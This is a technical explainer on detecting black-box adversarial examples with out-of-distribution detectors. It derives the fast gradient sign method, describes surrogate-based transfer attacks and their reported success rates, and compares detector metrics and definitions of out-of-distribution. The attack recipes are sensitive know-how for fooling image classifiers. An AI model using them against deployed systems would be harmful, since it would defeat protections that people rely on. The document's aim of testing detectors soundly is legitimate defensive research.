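# Detecting black-box adversarial examples with out-of-distribution detectors

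## What are adversarial examples and out-of-distribution inputs, and how is a detector scored?

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. It learns from labelled training images and tends to do well on new images of the same sort. Two kinds of input often make it return a wrong label with high confidence. An adversarial example is an image that somebody has deliberately altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is an image unlike the training images, such as a photograph of a house number given to a network trained only on animals and vehicles.

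To catch OOD inputs, researchers have built detectors, which are add-on programs that examine each input, or the network's response to it, and flag whatever looks unusual. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Multiple Semantic Label Representations*, Shalev, Adi and Keshet (2018) tried this approach on adversarial examples and reported good results, but conceded that it was unclear whether adversarial examples are out-of-distribution at all. The value of such a result depends heavily on what counts as an attack and how the detector is scored.

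### Logits and softmax probabilities

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, the logit, and a higher logit means more evidence for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The probabilities add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. For example, if three classes have logits 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Raising the first logit to 5 increases its probability to about 0.94. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, not their overall level.

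Confidence is misleading partly because softmax uses the exponential function. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) point out in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* that small additions to the logits can change the probabilities a great deal, so the output is rarely near-uniform, even for nonsense. An ordinary softmax also has no entry for "none of these". When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the top probability averaged 91%.

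### Adversarial examples and the attacker's knowledge

Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, define an adversarial example $x'$ of an image $x$ by two conditions:

$$x' = x + \delta, \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \quad f(x') \ne f(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the label the classifier gives to $x$, $\delta$ is the perturbation, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation size, the limit on how large $\delta$ may be. The subscript $p$ determines how the size of $\delta$ is measured. When $p = \infty$, $\epsilon$ limits the change to any single pixel. When $p = 2$, it limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so a few pixels may change a lot if the others don't change.

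The limits on how much an attack may change each pixel are small. On a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, an ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of 1/255. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) allowed one step by default, and *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) allowed four in its attacks with a per-pixel limit. Shalev and colleagues used 0.007, a little under two steps, with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single update.

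A perturbation that stays within $\epsilon$ but does not change the predicted label produces an attacked image, not an adversarial example. The meaning of a detection figure therefore depends on whether the attacked group contains all attacked images or only the adversarial examples.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals, but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs, or may compute the perturbation on another model and submit the result. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker builds after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of that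 defence.

NIST treats adaptive attacks as a type of white-box attack. This can be confusing when the defence is a detector added to a classifier, because an attacker may know everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. For example, most of the attacks in Gursoy and Mansard's main test use the classifier's gradients but are not designed to evade the detector.

### Out-of-distribution inputs

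The training distribution is like an endless supply of images of the same kinds, in the same proportions, as the training set. An in-distribution input comes from that supply, and an out-of-distribution input comes from a different one. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), Hendrycks and Gimpel coined the phrase "out-of-distribution detection". They also made detection easy to test by using an existing dataset to represent the other distribution.

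The usual test case pairs two such datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (Street View House Numbers). Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes the first as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. A researcher trains a network on 50,000 of them, then shows it the remaining 10,000 mixed with SVHN images. SVHN has over 600,000 pictures of digits, and the TensorFlow catalogue lists a version cropped to 32 by 32 pixels, so image size does not distinguish the two sets. None of the CIFAR-10 classes is a digit, so any label the network gives an SVHN image is wrong, and the detector should flag the image.

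In other pairings, the two datasets overlap. Shalev and colleagues trained a network on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100 and used LSUN, a collection of scenes, as the outliers. The network labelled 56% of the LSUN bedrooms "bed" and 26% of the bridges "bridge". Those labels are reasonable, so a detector that lets such images through has hardly made a mistake. Chen and colleagues exclude such cases in their definition by assuming that the two distributions share no classes.

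Karunanayake and colleagues distinguish semantic shift, where the input belongs to a class absent from training, from covariate shift, where the class is familiar but the image has changed. They put adversarial examples under covariate shift, because a photograph of a truck with an invisible perturbation still shows a truck. Researchers disagree about whether that makes adversarial examples out-of-distribution.

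### From a score to a decision

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ from the input $x$ and compares it with a threshold $\gamma$. It accepts $x$ if $S(x) > \gamma$ and flags it otherwise, so a high score means normal. In the detector of Hendrycks and Gimpel, the score is the largest softmax probability. Lust and Condurache (2020), in *A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks*, and Gursoy and Mansard use the opposite convention, where a high score means suspicious. Multiplying by −1 converts one convention into the other.

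The score can be useful even if it is inaccurate as a probability. In the MNIST experiment, the network's top probability averaged 91% on noise images, but in about 90% of pairs of one digit and one noise image, it was higher for the digit. A high enough threshold will therefore separate most digits from most of the noise.

A defender usually has plenty of clean images but no examples of future attacks. When a detector needs a fixed threshold, Gursoy and Mansard therefore set it using only clean images. They place it at the 95th percentile of the scores on a held-out set, which means flagging 5% of clean inputs.

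### Detection rate, false rejection rate and AUROC

The detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false rejection rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Both are needed to judge a detector, since one that flags everything has a detection rate of 100% but also rejects every clean input.

Suppose four clean images score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 for normality, and four attacked images score 0.75, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A threshold of 0.65 accepts three of the four clean images and one of the four attacked ones. The detection rate is 75% and the false rejection rate 25%. Other thresholds give other pairs of rates:

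| Threshold | Attacked images flagged (detection rate) | Clean images flagged (false rejection rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| 0.65 | 3 of 4 (75%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| 0.78 | 4 of 4 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

The receiver operating characteristic curve plots the detection rate against the false rejection rate for every possible threshold. The area under it, AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number that does not depend on a particular threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen clean image looks more normal to the detector than a randomly chosen attacked one. The example has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one clean and one attacked image. The attacked image at 0.75 scores higher than the clean images at 0.7 and 0.6, and the other 14 pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 14/16 = 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Many papers report AUROC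 as a percentage.

An AUROC below 50% means that the detector tends to rate attacked images as more normal than clean ones, though a value just below 50% is close to chance. Chen and colleagues tested the largest-softmax detector with CIFAR-10 as the training set and found an AUROC of 91.61%, averaged over six sets of outliers. They then perturbed the CIFAR-10 images to lower the network's confidence and the outliers to raise it. The AUROC fell to 10.34%, meaning that an outlier looked more normal than a CIFAR-10 image in about nine pairs out of ten. Reversing the score would in principle turn 10% into 90%, but the defender would have to know that the attack was under way, and the reversed detector would fail on ordinary outliers.

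AUROC can also make a detector look better than it is, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. With no attack, the same softmax detector had an AUROC of 91.61%, but it accepted 51.67% of the outliers when Chen and colleagues set the threshold to accept 95% of the in-distribution images.

AUROC also ignores how rare attacks are. If ten of 10,000 images are attacked, a detector that catches all ten at a false rejection rate of 5% will also flag about 500 clean images, so only about one alarm in fifty is real. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel report a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, where precision is the share of alarms that are real. They used softmax confidence to find the digits that their MNIST network had misread, which made up only 1.7% of the images. AUROC was 97%, but the area under the precision-recall curve was 48%.

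AUROC can differ between papers even when they use the same datasets and nominally the same detector. For softmax confidence with CIFAR-10 against SVHN, *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) lists values of 89.9%, 90.6% and 91.8% from three earlier studies, while Shalev and colleagues got 97.2%. A gap of several points between two papers may come from how each team trained its network.

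### The two meanings of FPR95

FPR95 is short for "false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%", but which group counts as positive varies between papers.

Both Shalev and colleagues and Chen and colleagues treat in-distribution images as the positives. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of those images, then report the share of outliers it also accepts. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) define the measure the same way. Gursoy and Mansard treat the outliers as the positives; in their attack tests, the outliers are attacked images. They set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of the outliers, then report the share of clean images it also flags. Under both conventions, lower is better and random guessing scores 95%, so a glance at a table won't show which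 one was used.

The eight images from before show how much the two FPR95 conventions can differ on the same scores. Each group has only four images, so reaching 95% means getting all four right. Shalev and Chen's convention requires accepting every clean image, so the threshold must be below 0.6. One of the four attacked images is then accepted too, which gives an FPR95 of 25%. To flag every attacked image, as Gursoy and Mansard's convention requires, the threshold must be 0.75 or higher, and the detector wrongly flags two of the four clean images, for an FPR95 of 50%. AUROC avoids this problem because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, it doesn't change when you swap which group is positive and reverse the sign of the score.

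Subtracting Shalev and Chen's version of FPR95 from 100% gives the share of outliers flagged at a false rejection rate of 5%. The softmax detector of Shalev and colleagues has an FPR95 of 7.19% for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, so it flags 92.81% of the house numbers while rejecting 5% of the CIFAR-10 images. Gursoy and Mansard's figures can't be converted this way. In their test, softmax confidence has an average FPR95 of 85.24% over ten attacks on ResNet-50, a widely used image network. Catching 95% of the attacked images would thus mean flagging about 85% of the clean ones, and we can't tell from this figure how many attacks would be caught at a tolerable false rejection rate. Their threshold also depends on the scores of the attacked images, which a defender would not have in advance.

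Some papers mix the two vocabularies. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, calls the outliers positive but sets the threshold where 95% of the in-distribution data is correctly classified. Taken literally, this would give every detector a false positive rate of 5%, so the intended figure is presumably the share of outliers accepted as in-distribution. *OpenOOD* (2022), which introduced a widely used benchmark, explains AUROC with in-distribution images as the positives, but according to Gursoy and Mansard, the benchmark's evaluation software treats outliers as the positives. Anyone comparing FPR95 figures from two papers has to check each paper's definition first, and sometimes its code.

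## How does a surrogate model produce a black-box fast-gradient-sign attack?

Testing a detector requires attacked images, which many researchers make with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived FGSM from a linear approximation of the classifier's loss. The method uses a network's gradients, which an attacker cannot compute for a target classifier whose parameters are secret. In a black-box transfer attack, the attacker instead computes the perturbation on a surrogate model and sends the altered image to the target.

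### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

The loss $J(x, y)$ is a number that is high when the classifier gives the correct label $y$ a low probability. Training lowers the loss by adjusting the network's parameters. The attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss. The gradient of the loss at $x$ has one entry $g_i$ for each pixel value, which measures how fast the loss rises as that value rises. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

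$$J(x + \delta, y) \approx J(x, y) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i$$

The attacker may change each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ and wants the sum to be as large as possible. Each term can reach at most $\epsilon |g_i|$, and it does so when $\delta_i$ is $+\epsilon$ for a positive $g_i$ and $-\epsilon$ for a negative one. This gives the attack:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

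Under the approximation, the loss rises by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. The perturbation uses only the sign of each gradient component, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as one that affects it strongly. The method is fast because one backward pass through the network computes the whole gradient. In practice, the attacker also clips any value outside the valid pixel range.

The same reasoning explains why tiny changes can have a large effect. In a linear model with $n$ inputs and weights of average size $m$, the attack shifts the output by $\epsilon m n$. The total shift therefore grows with the number of pixels, even though the limit on each pixel stays the same. For logistic regression, which is linear up to its final step, FGSM is the most damaging perturbation of its size. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and with $\epsilon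 = 0.25$ its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are linear enough for the attack to work. On CIFAR-10, with $\epsilon = 0.1$, their network mislabelled 87.15% of the attacked images and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) later tested the assumption directly and found that networks are less linear in the FGSM direction than in random directions. This counts against the linear explanation of why adversarial examples exist, but it doesn't invalidate the attack, which only needs the loss to be higher at the end of the step than at the start.

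The value 0.007, which Shalev and colleagues used, comes from a demonstration in the 2014 paper. On the input scale of GoogLeNet, the network attacked there, 0.007 was one brightness step. On a scale from 0 to 1 it is nearly two, so perturbation sizes are comparable only when the pixel scales match.

### From the surrogate to the target

The attacker needs a surrogate for roughly the same task, either a public model or one trained for the purpose. They compute the surrogate's gradient for an image, move each pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign at that pixel, and send the result to the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) specifies full access to the surrogate and no queries to the target while the attacker is preparing the image. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls this "one-shot" transfer, because the attacker gets no feedback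 to improve a failed attempt. The surrogate stands in only for the classifier. If the attacker also imitates the detector, the attack is adaptive.

A linear example shows how a perturbation made for one model can work on another. The numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour channels has 150,528 pixel values. Suppose that the surrogate's logit for the correct class is a weighted sum of those values, with weights of average size 0.01. With $\epsilon = 0.007$, FGSM lowers the logit by

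$$0.007 \times 0.01 \times 150{,}528 \approx 10.5$$

The target's weights differ from the surrogate's but have the same average size. Suppose that 60% of them have the same sign as the surrogate's, and that this share is the same for large and small weights. The perturbation then lowers the target's logit through 60% of the pixel values and raises it through the other 40%. The net drop is 20% of the full shift, or about 2.1. In the earlier example with logits of 4, 2 and 1, a drop of 2.1 would leave the first class at 1.9, just below the second, and the label would change.

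Random-sign changes of the same size would have almost no effect. Their effects cancel on average, and for weights of equal size the standard deviation of the shift is $0.007 \times 0.01 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.03$. A sign agreement of 60%, only modestly better than chance, produces a shift nearly 80 times that standard deviation over 150,528 values.

### Why would two networks agree?

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, so a perturbation that works against one tends to work against the others. The perturbation only has to have a positive dot product with the target's gradient and a large enough $\epsilon$. To test this, they generated adversarial examples on a deep digit-recognition network and classified them with a much simpler softmax classifier. When both models were wrong, they predicted the same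 wrong digit 84.6% of the time.

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) disputed this for large networks. They compared five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found that the gradients of different networks were almost orthogonal. They pointed instead to the networks' decision boundaries, the surfaces where the predicted label changes, which lay in similar places in all five.

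Attacks can still transfer between models with nearly orthogonal gradients, however, because small agreements add up over many dimensions. If all weights in the illustration have the same size, a sign agreement of 52% gives a cosine of 0.04 between the two weight vectors, which makes them nearly orthogonal. The target's logit would still move by about 0.4, roughly 15 times the standard deviation for random signs. Liu and colleagues' measurement therefore weakens the claim that networks learn nearly the same weights, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that their gradients agree in sign slightly more often than chance.

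### Early transfer rates

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained for them and hosted online. They could submit images and see the labels, but had no access to the model. They started with 150 MNIST digits and trained a surrogate on the labels MetaMind's classifier gave them. They then created new images by shifting the old ones in directions that changed the surrogate's output, and submitted these for labelling too. After six rounds, the surrogate classified only 81.20% of test digits correctly, but MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of the images produced by applying FGSM to the surrogate with $\epsilon = 0.3$. When they started instead with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 78.72%.

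They also reached 96.19% against a model hosted by Amazon and 88.94% against one hosted by Google, using logistic regression as the surrogate. According to *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), this took 800 queries, and Amazon's model was a logistic regression too. On the MNIST scale, an $\epsilon$ of 0.3 is about 76 brightness steps, compared with one to four in the detection tests described earlier. Nearly black-and-white digits stay readable under such a change, but we can learn little from the MetaMind rates about small perturbations of photographs.

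Liu and colleagues chose 100 ImageNet photographs that all five of their networks labelled correctly, so every error after the attack was new. Their main one-step attack was a variant of FGSM that changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient. With a root-mean-square change of about 23 on a scale from 0 to 255, each network mislabelled between 75% and 93% of the images made using any one of the others. FGSM transferred less well with the same root-mean-square change. Perturbing the images against four networks at once worked much better. Using a slower, iterative attack, this made the fifth network mislabel at least 94% of the images with a smaller change of about 17.

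Liu and colleagues found that iterative attacks with a root-mean-square change below 2 on a 0-to-255 scale could fool the surrogate, but the images did not transfer well. An FGSM perturbation of 0.007 on the 0-to-1 scale is a change of about 1.8 on their scale. FGSM is a different attack, but their result gives reason to expect many failed transfers in tests at that size, such as Shalev and colleagues' test from VGG-19 to DenseNet-121.

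### Transfer rates in 2026

In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran over a hundred transfer attacks under common settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style images, with ResNet-50 as the usual surrogate and $\epsilon = 16/255$, about nine times 0.007. The table shows the percentage of attacked images each network mislabelled under FGSM and four later attacks. VGG-16 and Inception-v3 are convolutional networks like the surrogate, while ViT and Swin are vision transformers, a newer design that divides the image into patches.

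| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9 | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

FGSM fails about half the time even on its own surrogate. I-FGSM replaces the single step with ten smaller ones and recomputes the gradient each time. It fools the surrogate almost always but transfers less well than FGSM. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker transfer to overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploits peculiarities of the surrogate that other networks don't share. Later methods are designed to avoid this. MI-FGSM carries momentum from one step to the next, MEF looks for perturbations that still work after small changes, and OPS computes its gradients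 through randomly transformed and perturbed inputs. FGSM is a weak transfer attack by current standards, so catching it doesn't show that a detector can catch MEF or OPS.

Wang and colleagues count every label that differs from the true one, so some of these errors probably have nothing to do with the attack. One of their targets is an adversarially trained network, meaning its training included attacked images. It mislabels about 40% of the images under each of several weak attacks, including FGSM and I-FGSM, most likely because it also mislabels a large share of the clean images.

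The usual test conditions may also favour the attacker. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, point out that supposedly black-box attacks often rely on the target's training dataset or number of classes, and find that this inflates transfer rates. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) criticizes the common setting of a ResNet-50 surrogate with $\epsilon = 16/255$. At that perturbation size, a well-chosen surrogate is enough to produce high success rates, so the setting can overestimate how well an attack method transfers.

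### How the surrogate, the architecture and epsilon change the rate

Papernot and colleagues compared nine surrogate architectures against one digit classifier, with $\epsilon = 0.4$, and found transfer rates from 43.48% to 75.74%. They describe the effect of architecture as limited, though the highest rate was about 1.7 times the lowest. The best surrogate copied the target's architecture, and removing all convolutional layers lowered the rate most. A surrogate's accuracy mattered less. On traffic signs, adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy transferred as well as or better than those from two surrogates with 71.42%.

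In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the difference between architecture families was larger. FGSM images generated using ResNet-50 fooled the other convolutional networks 33% to 55% of the time, but the four transformer-type networks 12% to 19% of the time.

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, varied the images as well as the architecture. They attacked classifiers that label a face as real or fake, with $\epsilon = 9/255$. FGSM succeeded 71.7% of the time when the surrogate was the target itself and 56.5% when its architecture was different. With images from a second dataset, which the classifiers had not seen in training, the rates were 48.4% and 49.2%, so changing the architecture made almost no difference. These last two rates are hard to interpret because the classifiers were much less accurate on the second dataset even before the attack.

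It is less clear whether an attacker should choose a surrogate that is hard to fool. *Defense That Attacks* argues that robust models make better surrogates. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 models by their resistance to white-box attacks, then used a selection of them from across the ranking as surrogates for nine attacks. The correlations between robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. But it compared only defended models, so it doesn't settle whether attacks transfer better from a defended surrogate than from an undefended one.

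A larger $\epsilon$ usually raises the transfer rate, sometimes abruptly. For one of Papernot and colleagues' surrogates, the rate rose from 22.35% at $\epsilon = 0.25$ to 85.22% at $\epsilon = 0.5$. The linear approximation predicts something like this, since the shift in the logit grows in proportion to $\epsilon$ and the label changes once the shift exceeds the correct class's lead. On large networks, the gain can level off because the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to how the network behaves far from that image. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) cites an ImageNet experiment in which the error rate under FGSM stayed between about 63% and 69% as $\epsilon$ rose from 2 to 32, evidently measured in brightness steps.

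### Another meaning of "black-box"

"Black-box" can also refer to attacks that query the target repeatedly. Wang and colleagues distinguish score-based attacks, which use the target's numerical outputs to search for an adversarial example, from decision-based attacks, which use only its labels. The attacker sees whether each attempt brought the image closer to a wrong label and adjusts the next one. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) studies such attacks when queries are limited, and contrasts them with the approach of Papernot and colleagues, who queried the target to train a surrogate and then attacked that. Detection papers also use the term loosely. In *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022) call their attack black-box, but they trained a surrogate to imitate each target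 and attacked it in many steps, so their results are not directly comparable with those of a one-step attack on an independently trained surrogate.

### Consequences for detection tests

Many transferred images fail to fool the target, so a single detection rate doesn't show how many of the successful attacks a detector catches. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 transferred images fool the target, roughly the FGSM rate for Swin, and that a detector flags 600 of the 1,000. It may have caught all 200 adversarial examples or none of them, since all 600 flags could be on the 800 failed transfers. A fair test therefore needs separate detection rates for successful and failed transfers. It should also start from images that the target labels correctly when clean, as Liu and colleagues did, so that existing misclassifications aren't counted as successful attacks.

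Detection rates probably differ between the two groups. In the three-class example, lowering the first logit by 2.1 changes the label and reduces the highest probability from 0.84 to 0.44, while lowering it by 1 keeps the label and reduces the highest probability to 0.67. A confidence-based detector would therefore detect the successful attack more easily. But an attack that moves the image well past the decision boundary can produce high confidence in the wrong label, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' white-box test on CIFAR-10.

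A fair test also needs a control for the presence of noise. For each attacked image, the tester makes a second version by randomly adding $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ to each pixel value. Before clipping, the two perturbations are the same size by any usual measure, but the random one has no preferred direction. Liu and colleagues ran a similar check on the attack itself and found that random Gaussian noise fooled the networks far less often than their computed perturbations.

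If a detector flags 5% of clean images, 60% of transferred images and 55% of images perturbed with random signs, it is mostly responding to graininess and would probably flag harmless noisy photographs too. If the random-sign figure is only 6%, the direction of the perturbation must account for most of the detections of transferred images.

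## Do adversarial inputs count as out-of-distribution?

Shalev and colleagues left open whether adversarial inputs count as out-of-distribution (OOD). But they define an OOD example as one from a distribution other than the training distribution, and an attacked image almost certainly meets that definition. Their doubt makes sense only if "another distribution" means something narrower, and researchers have narrowed it in several incompatible ways.

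The definition of OOD affects how we interpret a detection rate. A detector that flags an attacked image has succeeded if such images count as OOD, but if they count as in-distribution, it has made the same mistake as rejecting a clean image.

### Four definitions

The broadest definition classifies inputs by the process that produced them. Attacked CIFAR-10 images go through an extra step, in which somebody computes a perturbation and adds it to the original image. This step produces a different distribution, so every attacked image counts as OOD, whether or not it fools the target model.

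Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) hold a version of this view in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. They treat the adversarial examples made from one class as a new distribution. They say this distribution still fits the real distribution of the class, since a perturbed 5 is still a 5, but differs from the approximation that the classifier has learned. Otherwise, they argue, the classifier would label the adversarial examples correctly. That last step is weak, because classifiers also mislabel some ordinary test images, which come from the training distribution.

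Defining membership by source is awkward for detection because a detector receives only an image's pixel values, not its history. The definition is also broad. Saving photographs at a lower quality is an extra step too, so it would make them OOD even if every classifier still labelled them correctly.

Chen and colleagues instead treat a perturbed image as belonging to the same distribution as the original if the perturbation leaves the image's true label unchanged. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a perturbed image of a truck is therefore still in-distribution, and a perturbed image of a house number is still OOD. Their reason is that a car may fail to stop if its detector rejects a stop sign because of a perturbation that nobody can see.

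This is a stipulation, so no experiment can refute it, but it is unclear how far it extends. A pencil sketch of a truck also shows a truck, although it looks nothing like the photographs in CIFAR-10. Chen and colleagues avoid such cases by allowing only a small change to each pixel. But their justification, that the meaning stays the same, applies equally to the sketch.

Under a density definition, an input is OOD if it falls where training data are rare. *TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026) describes "data-centric" detectors, which model the distribution of the training inputs and flag inputs that are unlikely under it. By this definition, whether an attacked image is OOD depends on how far and in which direction the perturbation moves it.

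*Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Averly and Chao, 2023) proposes the remaining definition, which is based on the input's effect on the model. Under this definition, a detector should reject an input exactly when the deployed classifier mislabels it. An image from a new class always meets this condition because the classifier has no correct label to give. An image from a familiar class in an unfamiliar style meets it only if the classifier gets it wrong. The detector should also reject ordinary test images that the classifier mislabels.

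Averly and Chao developed their proposal because researchers disagree about whether to reject or accept all images whose class is familiar but whose appearance has changed. They point out that rejecting them all would be right for a classifier that mislabelled every such image, and accepting them all would be right for one that never did. Real classifiers mislabel some of these images and label others correctly.

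Their examples are natural changes, such as sketches of ImageNet classes. If their rule is applied to attacks, a detector should reject an adversarial example that fools the target model and accept one that fails to transfer. Whether an image counts as OOD then depends on the target. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, VGG-16 mislabelled far more of the FGSM images made on ResNet-50 than Swin did, so many of them would be OOD for VGG-16 but not for Swin.

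Kozyra and Reinert also care about the effect on the model, but treat it as a matter of degree. Let $p$ be the density of the training data, $q$ the density of the test data, and $f$ an output of the model, such as the probability of one class. They measure a shift by

$$S = -\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\big[\nabla f(x) \cdot \big(\nabla \log q(x) - \nabla \log p(x)\big)\big]$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ points in the direction where a small change to the input raises the output fastest. The difference in the inner brackets points towards inputs that are more common in the test data than in the training data. Their dot product is zero when they are perpendicular. A small shift in a direction that strongly affects the output can therefore contribute much more than a large shift in directions that don't affect it.

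FGSM computes its direction from a gradient, so on this view a white-box FGSM perturbation is close to the worst case. A transferred perturbation is effective only to the extent that the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's.

In a two-dimensional experiment, Kozyra and Reinert shifted the data in various directions. The model's prediction error varied with the direction and peaked when the shift followed the model's most sensitive direction, while a density-based score stayed nearly constant. Error can therefore change when the density score barely does, though a two-dimensional example can't show how often this happens with images.

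The four definitions give different answers for the same images:

| Definition | Attacked image that fools the target | Attacked image that doesn't | Clean image the target mislabels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | OOD | OOD | In-distribution |
| Meaning | In-distribution | In-distribution | In-distribution |
| Density | Depends on where it lands | Depends on where it lands | Usually in-distribution |
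| Effect on the model | OOD | In-distribution | OOD |

The definition of out-of-distribution can also change which detector looks best. Averly and Chao found that no single method was best at detecting all three kinds of input they tested: images from new classes, misclassified images in an unfamiliar style, and misclassified ordinary images.

Karunanayake and colleagues place adversarial examples and OOD inputs on a chart with covariate shift on one axis and semantic shift on the other. On the covariate axis, adversarial examples are closest to the training data, followed by changes of style and then of domain. On the semantic axis, new classes are closer to the training data the more they resemble a known class. A perturbed image from a new class is an "adversarial OOD" input.

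This survey thus treats both kinds of input as distributional shifts but reserves the term OOD for new classes. Its usage is closest to that of Chen and colleagues, although it also argues that one method might handle both kinds because their patterns may be similar. The chart places adversarial examples where it does because people can't see the perturbation, but an invisible change may still be large by another measure.

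### A density calculation

The following example is an idealisation, not a model of real photographs. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 pixel values. Suppose that each value varies around its mean $\mu_i$ independently of the others, with a Gaussian distribution and a standard deviation of 0.1. The density at an image $x$ then depends only on the squared length of its deviation from the mean:

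$$\|x-\mu\|^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{3072} (x_i - \mu_i)^2$$

The density falls as this sum, the image's squared length, increases. The sum has an average of 3,072 × 0.01 = 30.72 and a standard deviation of $0.01 \times \sqrt{2 \times 3072} \approx 0.78$, so it is between 29.2 and 32.3 for about 95% of images.

Now an attacker changes every pixel value by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$. The new squared length is

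$$\|x+\delta-\mu\|^2 = \|x-\mu\|^2 + 2\,\delta \cdot (x-\mu) + 3072\,\epsilon^2$$

If the signs of the perturbation are unrelated to those of the image's own deviations, the middle term averages zero and the squared length grows by $3072\,\epsilon^2$ on average. The table's last column gives the approximate share of attacked images that a detector would flag if it rejected the 5% of clean images with the largest squared length.

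| $\epsilon$ | Average increase | In standard deviations | Attacked images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.047 | 0.06 | 5.7% |
| 2/255 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 8% |
| 4/255 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 25% |
| 8/255 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 98% |

This detector can barely distinguish attacked images from clean ones at 1/255, but at 8/255 almost every attacked image lies where clean images are rare. The effect grows with the square of $\epsilon$, so a perturbation eight times larger has 64 times the effect. In this idealised setting, attacked images become OOD by density within the range of perturbation sizes that researchers commonly use.

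Even here, an image can be rare without having low density. The density is highest at the mean image, where the squared length is zero, but images drawn from this distribution almost never come close to it. An attacker who moved every pixel slightly towards its mean would raise the density and still produce an unusual image.

Real images also vary much less in some directions than in others. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, for example, so the difference between two neighbours varies less than the brightness of the whole image. To calculate a Gaussian density, we divide the deviation in each direction by the standard deviation in that direction before squaring and adding. A small movement in a direction of little variation can therefore change the density a lot.

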